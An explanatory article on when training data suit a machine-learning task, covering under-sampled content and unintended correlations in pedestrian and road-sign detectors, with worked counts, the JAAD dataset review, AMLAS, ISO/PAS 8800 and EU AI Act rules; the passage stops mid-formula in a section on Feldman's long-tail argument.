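# Data suitability for machine learning: under-sampled content and unintended correlations

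## What it means for training data to suit a task

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match them. The model's rule comes from the examples rather than from a programmer, so faults in the examples carry over into the rule. Data is suitable for a task when it avoids two of these faults: too few examples of something that matters to the task, and a statistical link that the model can exploit but that is irrelevant to the task.

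The term comes from automated driving. Lydia Gauerhof, a research engineer at Robert Bosch, explained it in a University of York blog post, *Data suitability* (2021), using the example of a pedestrian detector. Such a detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around every person in images from a car's camera. It usually relies on a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of adjustable numbers. If few people in the training images wear shorts, the network is more likely to fail on people in shorts. The network may also learn a pattern irrelevant to the task and report dustbins as pedestrians. A car may hit a person its detector missed, and Gauerhof notes in her doctoral dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), that braking suddenly for a nonexistent pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision.

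She defines data as suitable when they are free from "under-sampling of relevant content" and from "unintended correlations". Such data reflect the intended functionality, meaning what the component should do, and under which conditions, as part of the system it serves. Gauerhof, Hagiwara and colleagues had used nearly the same definition four months before the post, in the workshop paper *Considering Reliability of Deep Learning Function to Boost Data Suitability* (2020), although the paper refers to unreliable behaviour and the post to unsafe behaviour.

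The examples of shorts and dustbins are illustrative, and the post gives no figures for either. The workshop paper reports actual errors, made by a detector that the team trained on JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving), a public collection of driving videos. The team searched eight test videos for mistakes that persisted across frames. The detector missed people who contrasted poorly with their background, and it mistook trees, lampposts and statues for pedestrians.

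It is not always obvious whether such an error comes from under-sampled content or an unintended correlation. A detector may mistake trees for people because the training images include too few trees with nobody nearby, or because trees and people tend to appear together in those images. Gauerhof and colleagues treated recurring errors as a sign of learnt correlations, then proposed adding more images of trees, which is a remedy for a shortage. The diagnosis and the remedy are compatible because the same gap in the data can be both a shortage and a source of correlation.

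The team also took the reliability of the trained network as "an essential measure for training data suitability". This is sensible in practice, because a person who only looks through the images cannot see some of the patterns a network learns. But it blurs the definition, which concerns the data and the task. A network's errors are incomplete evidence about these, because another network trained on the same images may fail in other places, and the result depends on which test videos the engineers chose.

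### The training set in place of a specification

In conventional software development, a specification states what a component must do, and engineers check the code against it. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, relies on this process. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how the standard applies to components that learn from examples. The standard assumes that a component's behaviour is fully specified, so that an assessor can trace the implementation back to a safety requirement and from there to the hazard it addresses. An assessor cannot do this with a training set, because it holds only some of the situations the component will meet. It is therefore "necessarily incomplete" as a specification, and nobody can be sure that it deals with every hazard.

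Training makes a model correct with respect to its training set, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, but it does not close the gap between that set and the task. If the training images show nobody in a wheelchair, a perfect fit to them is no evidence of how the model will handle people in wheelchairs. Salay and colleagues add that even a representative training set may hold too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare.

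Engineers may be unable to write a complete specification for perception. People recognise a pedestrian without being able to state the rule, and Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, so examples have to supply the rest. They offer one usable rule, that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, which helps to reject false detections but not to find a person in a raincoat behind a parked van. An annex to ISO 21448, the companion standard on hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, gives much the same reason for using machine learning. In the passage that Gauerhof quotes, it says that no one can specify a pedestrian's appearance in all its varieties for a rule-based algorithm. Using machine learning for such a task therefore means working from an incomplete specification, and a better data team can reduce that incompleteness but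 not remove it.

Salay and colleagues note that engineers can write requirements for a training set and check the set against them, using coverage as a proxy for completeness, as in software testing. However, four practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data. The study describes development as a process of discovering through experience and experiment what data is needed.

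An incomplete specification allows more than one rule. The thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes a prediction problem that engineers pose through a particular dataset as "underspecified". For example, "report people" and "report upright shapes on pavements" may fit the same images about equally well, though the engineers wanted only one of them. No one chooses which rule the network learns, because a network's properties "are not specified but emerge after training", according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), and imbalances in the data affect them.

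### Ten thousand image crops

The two faults can be counted in an invented dataset of 10,000 image crops, which are small pictures cut from larger street scenes. Each crop has a label, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", which is the answer the model should give. Each crop also has attributes, which are properties other than the label, such as the time of day or whether a pedestrian crossing is in view. A cell is one combination of label and attribute values, such as "pedestrian, no crossing in view".

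| | Crossing in view | No crossing in view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| No pedestrian | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Half of the crops show a pedestrian and half show a crossing, so counting either one alone reveals nothing unusual. The problem appears when the two are counted together, as in the table. Of the crops with a crossing, 95% show a pedestrian, compared with 5% of those without a crossing. The correlation coefficient between the label and the crossing is 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two always coincide.

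Training works on a quantity called the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. The training set is the collection of examples on which the algorithm adjusts the model, and ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, makes the average loss over that set as small as it can. For the 10,000 crops the average breaks up by cell:

average loss = 0.475 × (pedestrian, crossing) + 0.025 × (pedestrian, no crossing) + 0.025 × (no pedestrian, crossing) + 0.475 × (no pedestrian, no crossing)

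Each bracket stands for the mean loss within that cell. The two thin cells carry 5% of the total weight. A rule that ignores people and reports a pedestrian whenever it finds a crossing is right on 9,500 of the 10,000 crops and wrong on every crop in the thin cells. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on the unintended correlation and fails where the correlation does not hold. A model that recognised people would do better still, so training on this data need not produce the shortcut, but the shortcut can still achieve a low average loss.

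Engineers normally judge a model on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. If they set aside a random fifth of the crops, the test set will have roughly the same proportions as the rest, and the crossing rule will again score about 95%. Public benchmarks commonly work this way. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that the leading scores in image recognition come from test splits that researchers assume to share the distribution of the training data. It also warns that rare conditions tend to be under-represented in training data.

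The weakness appears when the car drives somewhere else. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In a suburb where all four cells were equally common, the crossing rule would be right half the time, no better than chance.

In this table the two faults share a cause. The cells "pedestrian, no crossing" and "no pedestrian, crossing" have too few examples, and this shortage also makes the crossing predictive of a pedestrian. Adding enough crops to those two cells would fix both faults. In other datasets, one fault can occur without the other.

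Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 crops show night scenes, 100 with a pedestrian and 100 without. Darkness is then uncorrelated with the label, so the detector cannot use it as a shortcut. The detector may still do badly at night because it had so few night pictures to learn from, which is a problem of under-sampling without an unintended correlation.

Suppose instead that the engineers collect a hundred times more data in the same proportions. They now have a million crops, with 25,000 in each thin cell, so there are more pictures of people away from crossings than there were crops in the original dataset. Few would call that content under-sampled. Yet 95% of the crops with a crossing still show a pedestrian, each cell has the same weight in the average loss, and the shortcut still scores 95%. Collecting more data in the same proportions can fix under-sampling, which depends on whether a cell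 has enough examples for the difficulty of its content, but it doesn't change the correlation, which depends on the proportions between cells.

Identifying either fault from the counts requires knowing the task. Legs and heads also correlate with the label "pedestrian", but there is no reason to remove that correlation. Whether people away from crossings are "relevant content" likewise depends on where and how the car will drive. For one scenario in her dissertation, Gauerhof and her co-authors assumed that pedestrians cross the road only at crossings. Under that assumption, the cell "pedestrian, no crossing" matters much less, but empty crossings still matter because the car should not stop at them unnecessarily. Without that assumption, the 250 crops of people elsewhere on the street may be the most important in the set.

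### Label accuracy, quantity and representativeness

Suitability is separate from label accuracy, since the correlation in the invented table would be just as strong even if every label were correct. Gauerhof and colleagues made this distinction when they sorted their detector's mistakes into ten categories. In one category, the detector's bounding box did not line up with the human annotator's, and in most of those cases the detector's box fitted the person better. In another, the annotators had left labels out. The team asked for better labelling to address both, but asked for more data of the right kind to address missed pedestrians and false detections of objects. Careless labelling can still make a dataset unsuitable. If annotators overlook people in the dark more often than in daylight, their omissions create a correlation between darkness and the label "no pedestrian".

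Quantity is also a poor guide because many of the images in a dataset can be nearly identical. JAAD's roughly 82,000 images come from 346 video clips, about 240 per clip, and consecutive frames of a street scene differ very little. Depending on the question, the effective size of the collection may be closer to the number of clips than to the number of images. Two hundred and fifty crops of one man at one kerb are less useful than 250 crops of different people. In the University of York post, Gauerhof accepted that variety can improve a detector, but held that quantity and variety together are still not enough to guarantee safe behaviour.

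"Representative", the word people most often use to praise a dataset, has no settled meaning. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller counted six uses of it in 1979, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found two more in writing on AI. They proposed three measurable concepts instead. A sample can be a reflection of a population, with the same proportions; it can provide coverage, including the population's variety in any proportions; or it can consist of representatives, typical cases that each stand for a group. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to a miniature of the population, and ten claimed representativeness without justification.

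A dataset can satisfy both reflection and coverage and still be unsuitable. If people and crossings tend to appear together in the city where the engineers filmed, the 10,000 crops accurately reflect that city, including the correlation. No cell is empty, so the crops also meet a basic requirement of coverage, which is to have at least one example from every relevant part of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe finer measures, including entropy, which is highest when every category has an equal share. The crops have an entropy of 1 bit for the crossing attribute alone, the maximum for two values. Across the four cells, they have about 1.29 bits out of a possible 2, so the problem shows up only when the two attributes are measured together.

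Zhioua and Binkytė (2023) complain in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* that writers on fairness also use "sampling bias" and "representation bias" inconsistently. They distinguish the effect of a training set that is too small but keeps its groups in their true proportions from the effect of one whose proportions are wrong. A shortage of night scenes could be either problem, depending on how much real driving happens at night. This distinction does not matter for Gauerhof's definition, because her standard is what the task requires, and a dataset that includes a rare condition in its true proportion may still have too few examples of it. In computer vision, "representation bias" can also mean the presence of shortcuts, so the term can refer to either of the two faults that her definition separates.

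*Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (2020) is closer to her usage. It treats under-representation as a mismatch between the distribution engineers expect and the one they have. Its example is again a self-driving car, whose data should adequately cover places where it is likely to meet pedestrians, such as residential areas and school zones. Whether a dataset meets the engineers' expectation can depend on how finely they state it. If they expect half the crops to show a crossing, the invented dataset matches exactly, but if they expect half the crops without a crossing to show a pedestrian, it misses by 45 percentage points.

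## Turning the intended function into data requirements

Engineers need to define a task before they can judge whether data suit it. For a self-driving car, they begin with what the car must do and work down to what the images must contain. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, did this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They started with a requirement for the whole car, that it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This would apply to any self-driving car, with or without machine learning. After writing their requirements, they compared them with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos.

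### From the car to the detector

The team first described the car and the conditions it would drive in. A camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws boxes around the people in them. The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, was UK roads in daylight and variable weather. Engineers may narrow the task by excluding night or snow from the ODD, for example, provided that something stops the car from driving itself in those conditions.

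The detector's requirements follow from the car's. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and place each within 50 centimetres of their true position. "Close" means within one metre. The team assumed that anyone this near intends to cross, and accepted that the car would sometimes stop unnecessarily. The detector may miss a person in at most one frame in five, because the component that receives its output ignores changes lasting a single frame.

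The 50-metre figure is based on an assumed speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. The car then stops in three seconds. Its average speed under steady braking is 30 km/h, so it travels about 25 metres in that time, whereas it would cover 50 metres without slowing down. The requirement is therefore stricter than the braking assumption alone demands, and leaves about a second and a half before the car must start to brake. The choice of distance affects the data because a person 50 metres away appears half as tall in the image as a person 25 metres away.

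The team added two requirements on robustness. The detector must perform as required in every situation the car may meet within the ODD, and it must keep doing so when other components fail in ways the engineers have defined, such as a scratched camera lens. Most of the requirements for variety in the data come from these two.

### Fourteen requirements and one public dataset

Gauerhof and colleagues grouped their data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17, under four properties. Relevant data resemble what the car will encounter, complete data include enough of the variety it will encounter, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data do not under-represent any class or feature. The table summarizes the requirements and the team's findings on JAAD.

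| Property | Requirement | What the team found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | RQ4–5: road scenes seen from a vehicle, with crossings of types found in the UK | 25 videos at marked or signalled crossings, filmed in North America and Eastern Europe; none in the UK and no pelican crossings |
| Relevant | RQ6: pedestrians of types who may use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy; no people with disabilities, no range of skin colour or ethnicity, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
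| Relevant | RQ7–8: image format and camera position like the car's | Met: compatible resolution, and a camera just below the mirror instead of just above it |
| Complete | RQ9–10: a sufficient range of environments and pedestrians within the ODD | Some rain and snow, and people of various ages, heights and walking speeds; no fog, no sunset, nobody running |
| Complete | RQ11: a sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most people very close to the car, few at 50 metres or more |
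| Complete | RQ12: a sufficient range of partly hidden pedestrians | Some, behind gates or the car in front |
| Complete | RQ13: a sufficient range of examples showing the effects of component failures | None |
| Accurate | RQ14–16: every pedestrian labelled, in a box that holds the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
| Balanced | RQ17: comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers, and little information about them |

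The two rules on box size are data requirements that follow from a safety requirement. Engineers check the 50-centimetre limit by comparing the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes. If an annotator's box cuts off an arm, a detector could pass the check while placing the person wrongly, so the box must contain the whole body. That condition alone would permit enormous boxes, which would mark free road as occupied, so the team also set an upper limit.

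The team applied its camera requirement, RQ7, leniently. It had justified RQ7 on the grounds that lenses differ in distortion, darkening towards the edges and colour fringing, and that these differences can cause a distribution shift. It then counted RQ7 as met because the resolutions were compatible, although resolution gives no evidence about lenses. The team also notes elsewhere in the paper that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras rather than the sensors usual on autonomous vehicles.

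Gauerhof and colleagues concluded, as they had expected, that JAAD was not sufficient for their scenario. JAAD's makers built it to study how pedestrians behave at the roadside, not for use in a British car. The same videos could suit a detector for another place and purpose.

JAAD fails most clearly where something is missing altogether, such as fog or pelican crossings. All five completeness requirements call for a "sufficient" range, but none gives a number. If JAAD had contained forty images of fog, engineers could not have told from the requirement whether that was enough. For one feature, groups of people, the team proposed checking the trained model. JAAD includes groups of up to 11, and if the detector did worse on groups than on individuals, the engineers should add more groups. This is workable, but engineers find out how much data is sufficient only after training.

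Practitioners report the same difficulty. In the interview study on specifying training data, they complained about missing guidelines for data selection. The study identified 17 challenges from ten interviews in the automotive and telecommunications industries. A list like RQ4 to RQ17 helps a data team decide which kinds of variety to look for, but not how many examples of each kind they need.

### Miss rates by size, occlusion and snow

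The team also trained a detector on JAAD and measured how often it missed people. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which they accept a box. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more people. The log-average miss rate combines the share of people missed across a range of thresholds into one figure, and lower is better. It does not describe the detector's performance at any single threshold, and it cannot show whether the detector meets the limit of one missed frame in five, which the team had no means of testing.

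For all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, the rate was 29.03%. The table below breaks it down by the person's height in the image and by how much of the person is blocked from view.

| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden | Snow, not hidden | Snow, 25–75% hidden | Snow, over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% | 39.30% | 47.01% | 55.89% |
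| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% | 13.78% | 19.08% | 27.65% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% | 9.08% | 19.92% | 32.21% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% | 4.44% | 7.92% | 12.39% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% | no figure | 15.77% | 34.00% |

Size affected the miss rate most. Among people in full view, the miss rate was 46.78% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall and 7.47% for people 200 to 400 pixels tall. It rose again to 10.76% for the largest people in the image, who are nearest the car. Occlusion raised the miss rate in every size band.

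The high miss rate for small figures is worrying because the safety requirement applies at 50 metres, where people look small, and JAAD shows few people at that distance. This shortage may explain the high rate, but a small figure also carries less information than a large one, so a detector might do badly on it even after training on a great many. The miss rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper also doesn't convert pixels into metres, so the table doesn't show how the detector would do at exactly 50 metres.

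Snow is a useful test of whether rare conditions produce errors. Only some of JAAD's images show snow, yet the detector missed small, fully visible pedestrians less often in those images (39.30%) than overall (46.78%). The miss rate was lower in snow in ten of the 14 comparisons the table allows. The exceptions were pedestrians of 100 to 200 pixels, at every level of visibility compared, and the largest, most hidden pedestrians.

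So the rarity of a condition does not predict error by itself. Dark coats may stand out against white ground. That would agree with the 2020 workshop paper on data suitability, which reported that a detector trained on JAAD missed people who contrasted poorly with their background. The crossing study did not test this explanation. It also gives no count of the snow images, which show snow on the ground but none falling, and JAAD's images come from only five locations, with most of the videos from one of them. The comparison is still a good reason not to rank data gaps by counts alone, since the counts might have made snow look like the priority when distance had the higher miss rate.

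### AMLAS and the number of cells

Several of the same researchers at York turned the approach into a general method. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages, from defining what the component must do to installing it in the finished system. The method produces a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

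In the data stage, engineers write requirements under the same four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They justify in a report why these requirements are enough to make a safe model possible. Then they gather three datasets, one to develop the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification, and log the decisions they made. Finally, they check the data against the requirements. The argument depends on two claims, that the requirements are sufficient and that the data meet them. The comparison with JAAD concerns only the second. A dataset can pass every check and still be unsuitable if a necessary requirement is missing.

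AMLAS allows data to fall short of a requirement if the engineers justify the discrepancy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast car, which matters for safety but is impractical to stage for the camera. They also ask for a justification of the relevance of JAAD, which has a limited range of crossing types, to the intended deployment. Allowing justified gaps makes the method usable, but two teams with the same gap could reach different verdicts depending on how well each argues.

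A worked example about road signs explains why gaps are unavoidable. A system must sort signs into 43 classes. The engineers divide the day into seven periods, from early morning to night. They distinguish seven kinds of weather (clear, and light and heavy versions of rain, fog and snow) and eight levels of occlusion, from 0% to 70% in steps of ten. Since every sign can occur in every combination of the other three, the number of cells is

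43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856.

A systematic check might reveal that the dataset has no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that, for most practical systems, the data cannot cover every combination of conditions. They ask engineers to identify the missing combinations and explain why these do not undermine the system's safety.

Each added distinction multiplies the number of cells. If the engineers also distinguished four levels of glare, they would have 67,424. Even without the glare levels, the roughly 52,000 images of German signs in a later worked example by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, would average only about three per cell. Real images are also spread unevenly across the cells. According to the AMLAS guidance, difficult conditions seldom coincide, so ordinary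 driving is unlikely to supply an image combining fog, rain, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

Engineers can reduce the number of cells by using coarser categories, but each cell then hides more variation. "Heavy rain" might include both a wet windscreen and spray from a lorry. A full table is therefore evidence of coverage only for the attributes and levels that the engineers chose. In the pedestrian study, clothing became an attribute because somebody thought about the British climate.

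### Balance that leaves a correlation in place

The requirements so far deal mainly with under-sampling. Gauerhof and colleagues come closest to addressing unintended correlations when they explain why they want variety. In their experience, complex models can become over-reliant on image features that vary too little in the data, which is how a shortcut can begin. However, they require only a sufficient range of each feature, and a feature can cover that range and still be correlated with the label.

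The invented dataset of 10,000 crops shows the difference. RQ17 requires comparable numbers of each relevant class and feature. The dataset meets this requirement when each property is counted separately, but the presence of a crossing still predicts the presence of a pedestrian.

More recent requirements have the same gap. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply AMLAS to road signs. For balance between classes, they ask for an equal number of examples of each sign in the Highway Code. They use "completeness" to mean that the features of interest are present for all classes, and ask for examples of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage.

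Suppose a dataset has 1,000 stop signs and 1,000 give-way signs, and 900 of the stop signs but 100 of the give-way signs appear in rain. The classes are equal in size, and both signs appear in wet and dry weather. The two smallest groups, stop signs in dry weather and give-way signs in rain, have 100 images each, which is enough to vary the glare and damage too. The dataset can therefore meet both requirements, but a model that guessed "stop" whenever it rained and "give way" otherwise would be right on 90% of the images.

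Hawkins and colleagues come closer to the problem when they discuss balance. They warn that a dataset with equal classes may still be biased with respect to features that matter, and they cite a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure whose training data came from a patient population that was 93.6% male. They ask engineers to report the balance of features as well as classes. But even if a report showed that half the patients were women, most of the sick patients could still be men.

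A requirement aimed at the correlation would compare the attribute across the labels. For the pedestrian detector it could read: the share of images with a crossing in view shall be the same, within an agreed tolerance, among images with a pedestrian and images without one. In symbols,

P(crossing | pedestrian) ≈ P(crossing | no pedestrian).

The invented dataset fails this requirement, with 95% on one side and 5% on the other. Engineers would need a similar requirement for every attribute that the detector should not depend on, but they can write one only for attributes they have thought of and recorded. Such a requirement can also make the data differ from the real world, where people do gather at crossings. That is acceptable, since a training set need not reproduce the natural frequency of everything in it, but it conflicts with any rule that requires the data to be representative in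 the sense of being a small-scale copy of the real world.

AMLAS already departs from natural proportions elsewhere, in its verification data. Paterson and colleagues hold that these data, which the developers never see, do not need to be balanced or complete and should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems.

The same road-sign example shows that engineers can balance a dataset by changing the task. The dataset had too few examples of some signs that warn of particular wildlife, so Paterson and colleagues merged these into a single class. They also discarded some of the plentiful speed-limit signs. Merging does no harm if the car should react the same way to every wildlife sign. Otherwise, the data team has changed the intended functionality to meet a requirement that was supposed to follow from it.

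### People who cross elsewhere

Data requirements derived from an intended function will omit whatever the function omits. To make their scenario concrete, Gauerhof and colleagues assumed that pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing. They stated this openly, and it is a reasonable simplification for a demonstration, but it affects the whole list of requirements. The detector must find people on or within a metre of the crossing, the range of distances is measured from the crossing, and the partly hidden pedestrians are all at crossings.

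A dataset could therefore meet all fourteen requirements without one image of a person walking out between parked cars. Every person in such a dataset would appear with a crossing, so the omission could also create an unintended correlation between people and crossings.

A second omission adds to this. The team mentioned that the car should not stop at a crossing unnecessarily, but did not pursue that requirement in the paper. As a result, the data requirements do not explicitly include crossings with nobody on them. If the engineers collected only what is on the list, the images could show people only near crossings and no crossing without people, and the network would have little basis for learning to distinguish people from crossings.

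AMLAS does not catch such omissions by itself. Its argument starts from the safety requirements allocated to the component and explicitly assumes that the engineers of the wider system identified them correctly. Hawkins and colleagues leave proof of this to the safety case for the whole system. They do instruct engineers to make hidden assumptions explicit and to report new failure modes to the system level, which gives a team the chance to question a rule such as "people cross only at crossings".

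Investigators found a similar omission after a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The NTSB found that the design made no provision for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. It also found that each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

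These findings establish a gap in the design. They are good evidence that engineers can leave people away from crossings out of the intended function, but weak evidence about what was in the training data. Uber's images may have contained too few people away from crossings, or too few people pushing bicycles, and either shortage could help explain the changing classifications, but the Board's findings do not show one. More images might have made the classification steadier, but the path predictor would still have discarded an object's history whenever its class changed. The Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone as the probable cause, and it criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers.

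### What standards and law ask of data

The main automotive document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends the existing standards on functional safety and functional insufficiencies to components that use AI. Its introduction says that the technology varies too widely and changes too fast for detailed requirements on every product, so the document focuses on principles that help a company make its own safety argument. It therefore doesn't set a general minimum number of foggy images, for example.

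According to Hawkins, who sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's, the document requires a defined life cycle for each dataset, from gathering to maintenance. Engineers must analyse the data for insufficiencies, find their root causes and consider whether the insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement. Each requirement on the dataset must also be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system.

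*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine dataset properties from the document: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness requires that the data cover the defined range of inputs, safety-critical situations and plausible disturbances. A dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night. Independence concerns information leaking between datasets, for example when neighbouring video frames end up in both training and test data, and does not rule out unintended correlations.

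None of the nine names refers to unintended correlations, but a team could still address them through the required safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend, among other techniques, the hazard and operability study, in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. "No" and "less" can point experts to missing night scenes. The classic version, from the chemical industry, also has the guideword "as well as", for something unwanted that accompanies what the designers intended. It fits the case of a crossing that appears with every pedestrian. An August 2024 ISO draft of the document includes headings on verifying feature selection and on saliency maps, which show the image regions that influenced a model's output. Both techniques could help expose a shortcut, but the headings are in an annex on measures for AI systems, separate from the clause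 on data.

ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, applies across industries. Its part on measures, published in 2024, covers long-established qualities such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, and adds others such as balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness and similarity. It gives a team a shared vocabulary and ways to compute scores. Unintended correlation is not one of its named characteristics, so a team that wants to control for it has to define its own comparison between label and attribute.

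The Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), describes a conflict that the other documents tend to leave unstated. The conflict is between coverage, which means having enough data for every case the engineers have distinguished, and uniformity, which means that each case appears about as often as it does in actual use. If a dangerous situation appears in one of every 10,000 images, a uniform dataset of 100,000 would contain ten examples of it, which may be far too few. Adding a thousand more would improve coverage but make the situation much more common in the dataset than in actual use. The guideline bases the balance on the system's purpose, with more emphasis on coverage where the engineers must avoid particular risks and more on uniformity where they want good overall performance. Neither criterion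 removes unintended correlations, because uniform data reproduce whatever correlations exist in use, and data with good coverage can still contain them, as the rainy stop signs do.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act puts some of this into law for high-risk AI systems. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use, which JAAD failed to do for UK roads. Providers must look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to affect health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take measures against those biases.

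The duty on bias is the closest any of these four texts comes to addressing unintended correlations. It would plainly cover a correlation between skin colour and a medical label. It might also cover one between crossings and pedestrians, since that can affect safety, but the article doesn't define bias as a statistical link or explain how to test for one. A provider could read the duty as a requirement to count groups of people.

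Article 10 and the Act's other high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 10 does not apply directly to systems that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle-approval rules for AI safety components. Developers of a pedestrian detector therefore still work from the automotive standards and the manufacturer's own list of requirements.

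## How under-sampled content makes a model fail

A shortage of examples can harm a model when engineers gather the data, when training averages the loss, and when the model forms its decision boundary, which separates the inputs it labels "pedestrian" from all others.

### Content missing from the sample

Let p be the prevalence of some content, meaning the share of all frames in which it appears. If engineers draw n frames independently, each frame lacks the content with probability 1 − p. The chance that every frame lacks it is

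P(none) = (1 − p)^n.

If people on mobility scooters appear in one frame in 10,000, a collection of 20,000 frames will contain about two such frames on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.9999^20,000, or about 13.5%. To reduce that chance below 1%, engineers need about 46,000 frames. Roads also have many other rare sights, and if there are a thousand equally rare ones, about 135 will be missing from the 20,000 frames.

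Video frames are not independent, so the real risk is higher. Fog, for example, usually lasts for a whole clip, and JAAD has only 346 clips. If one street scene in 1,000 is foggy, the chance that 346 independently chosen clips contain no fog is about 71%. Applying the formula to JAAD's 82,000 images instead would make fog seem practically certain to appear.

A model can succeed on content it has never seen. A detector trained without any images of scooter riders may still recognise one by the head and shoulders, as it would anyone else. But if it doesn't, the training data has no examples that would correct the error.

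### The weight of a rare cell

Content that does make it into the dataset counts in proportion to its frequency, like the thin cells among the image crops. Suppose that 1% of the frames show night scenes, and that a detector gets 40% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Its total error is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% = 0.40% + 1.98% = 2.38%.

Night frames account for only 0.4 percentage points of the total error. A developer who watches the total sees a detector that is right more than 97% of the time. Halving the error at night would reduce the total error by 0.2 points, but so would lowering the error on the other frames from 2% to 1.8%, which may be much easier.

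Training minimises the average loss instead of the error rate, but both averages weight night and day frames by their share of the data. Night frames still affect training, because frames that the network gets badly wrong tend to have a high loss, and in the example night frames make up 1% of the data but 17% of the errors. The weights matter most when improving performance at night makes it worse in daylight, as may happen in a small network that cannot fit both. A large network can often fit every training frame, and minimising the average then no longer requires a choice between night and day. A later section covers reweighting, which changes the weights directly.

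### The long tail

A network can fit every night frame in its training set and still fail on new ones. Many boundaries separate a hundred night frames correctly but classify frames outside the dataset differently. The boundary that training reaches depends partly on which hundred frames the engineers collected. More frames would rule out more of the wrong boundaries.

The extreme case is content with a single example. Statisticians traditionally advise against fitting isolated points too closely, since they may be errors or anomalies. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that following this advice makes a model less accurate whenever the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of content that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

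He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. "Pedestrian" might include people with umbrellas, people on scooters and people on stilts. A dataset will contain exactly one example of some of these. If the subpopulation is so rare that the model will almost never encounter it again, fitting the example gains almost nothing. If its frequency is around 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, fitting the example may improve the model across that subpopulation. With one picture of a person on a scooter and one of a person on stilts, the learner cannot tell which is more likely to appear again, so it has to fit both to be sure of fitting the useful one.

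Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where

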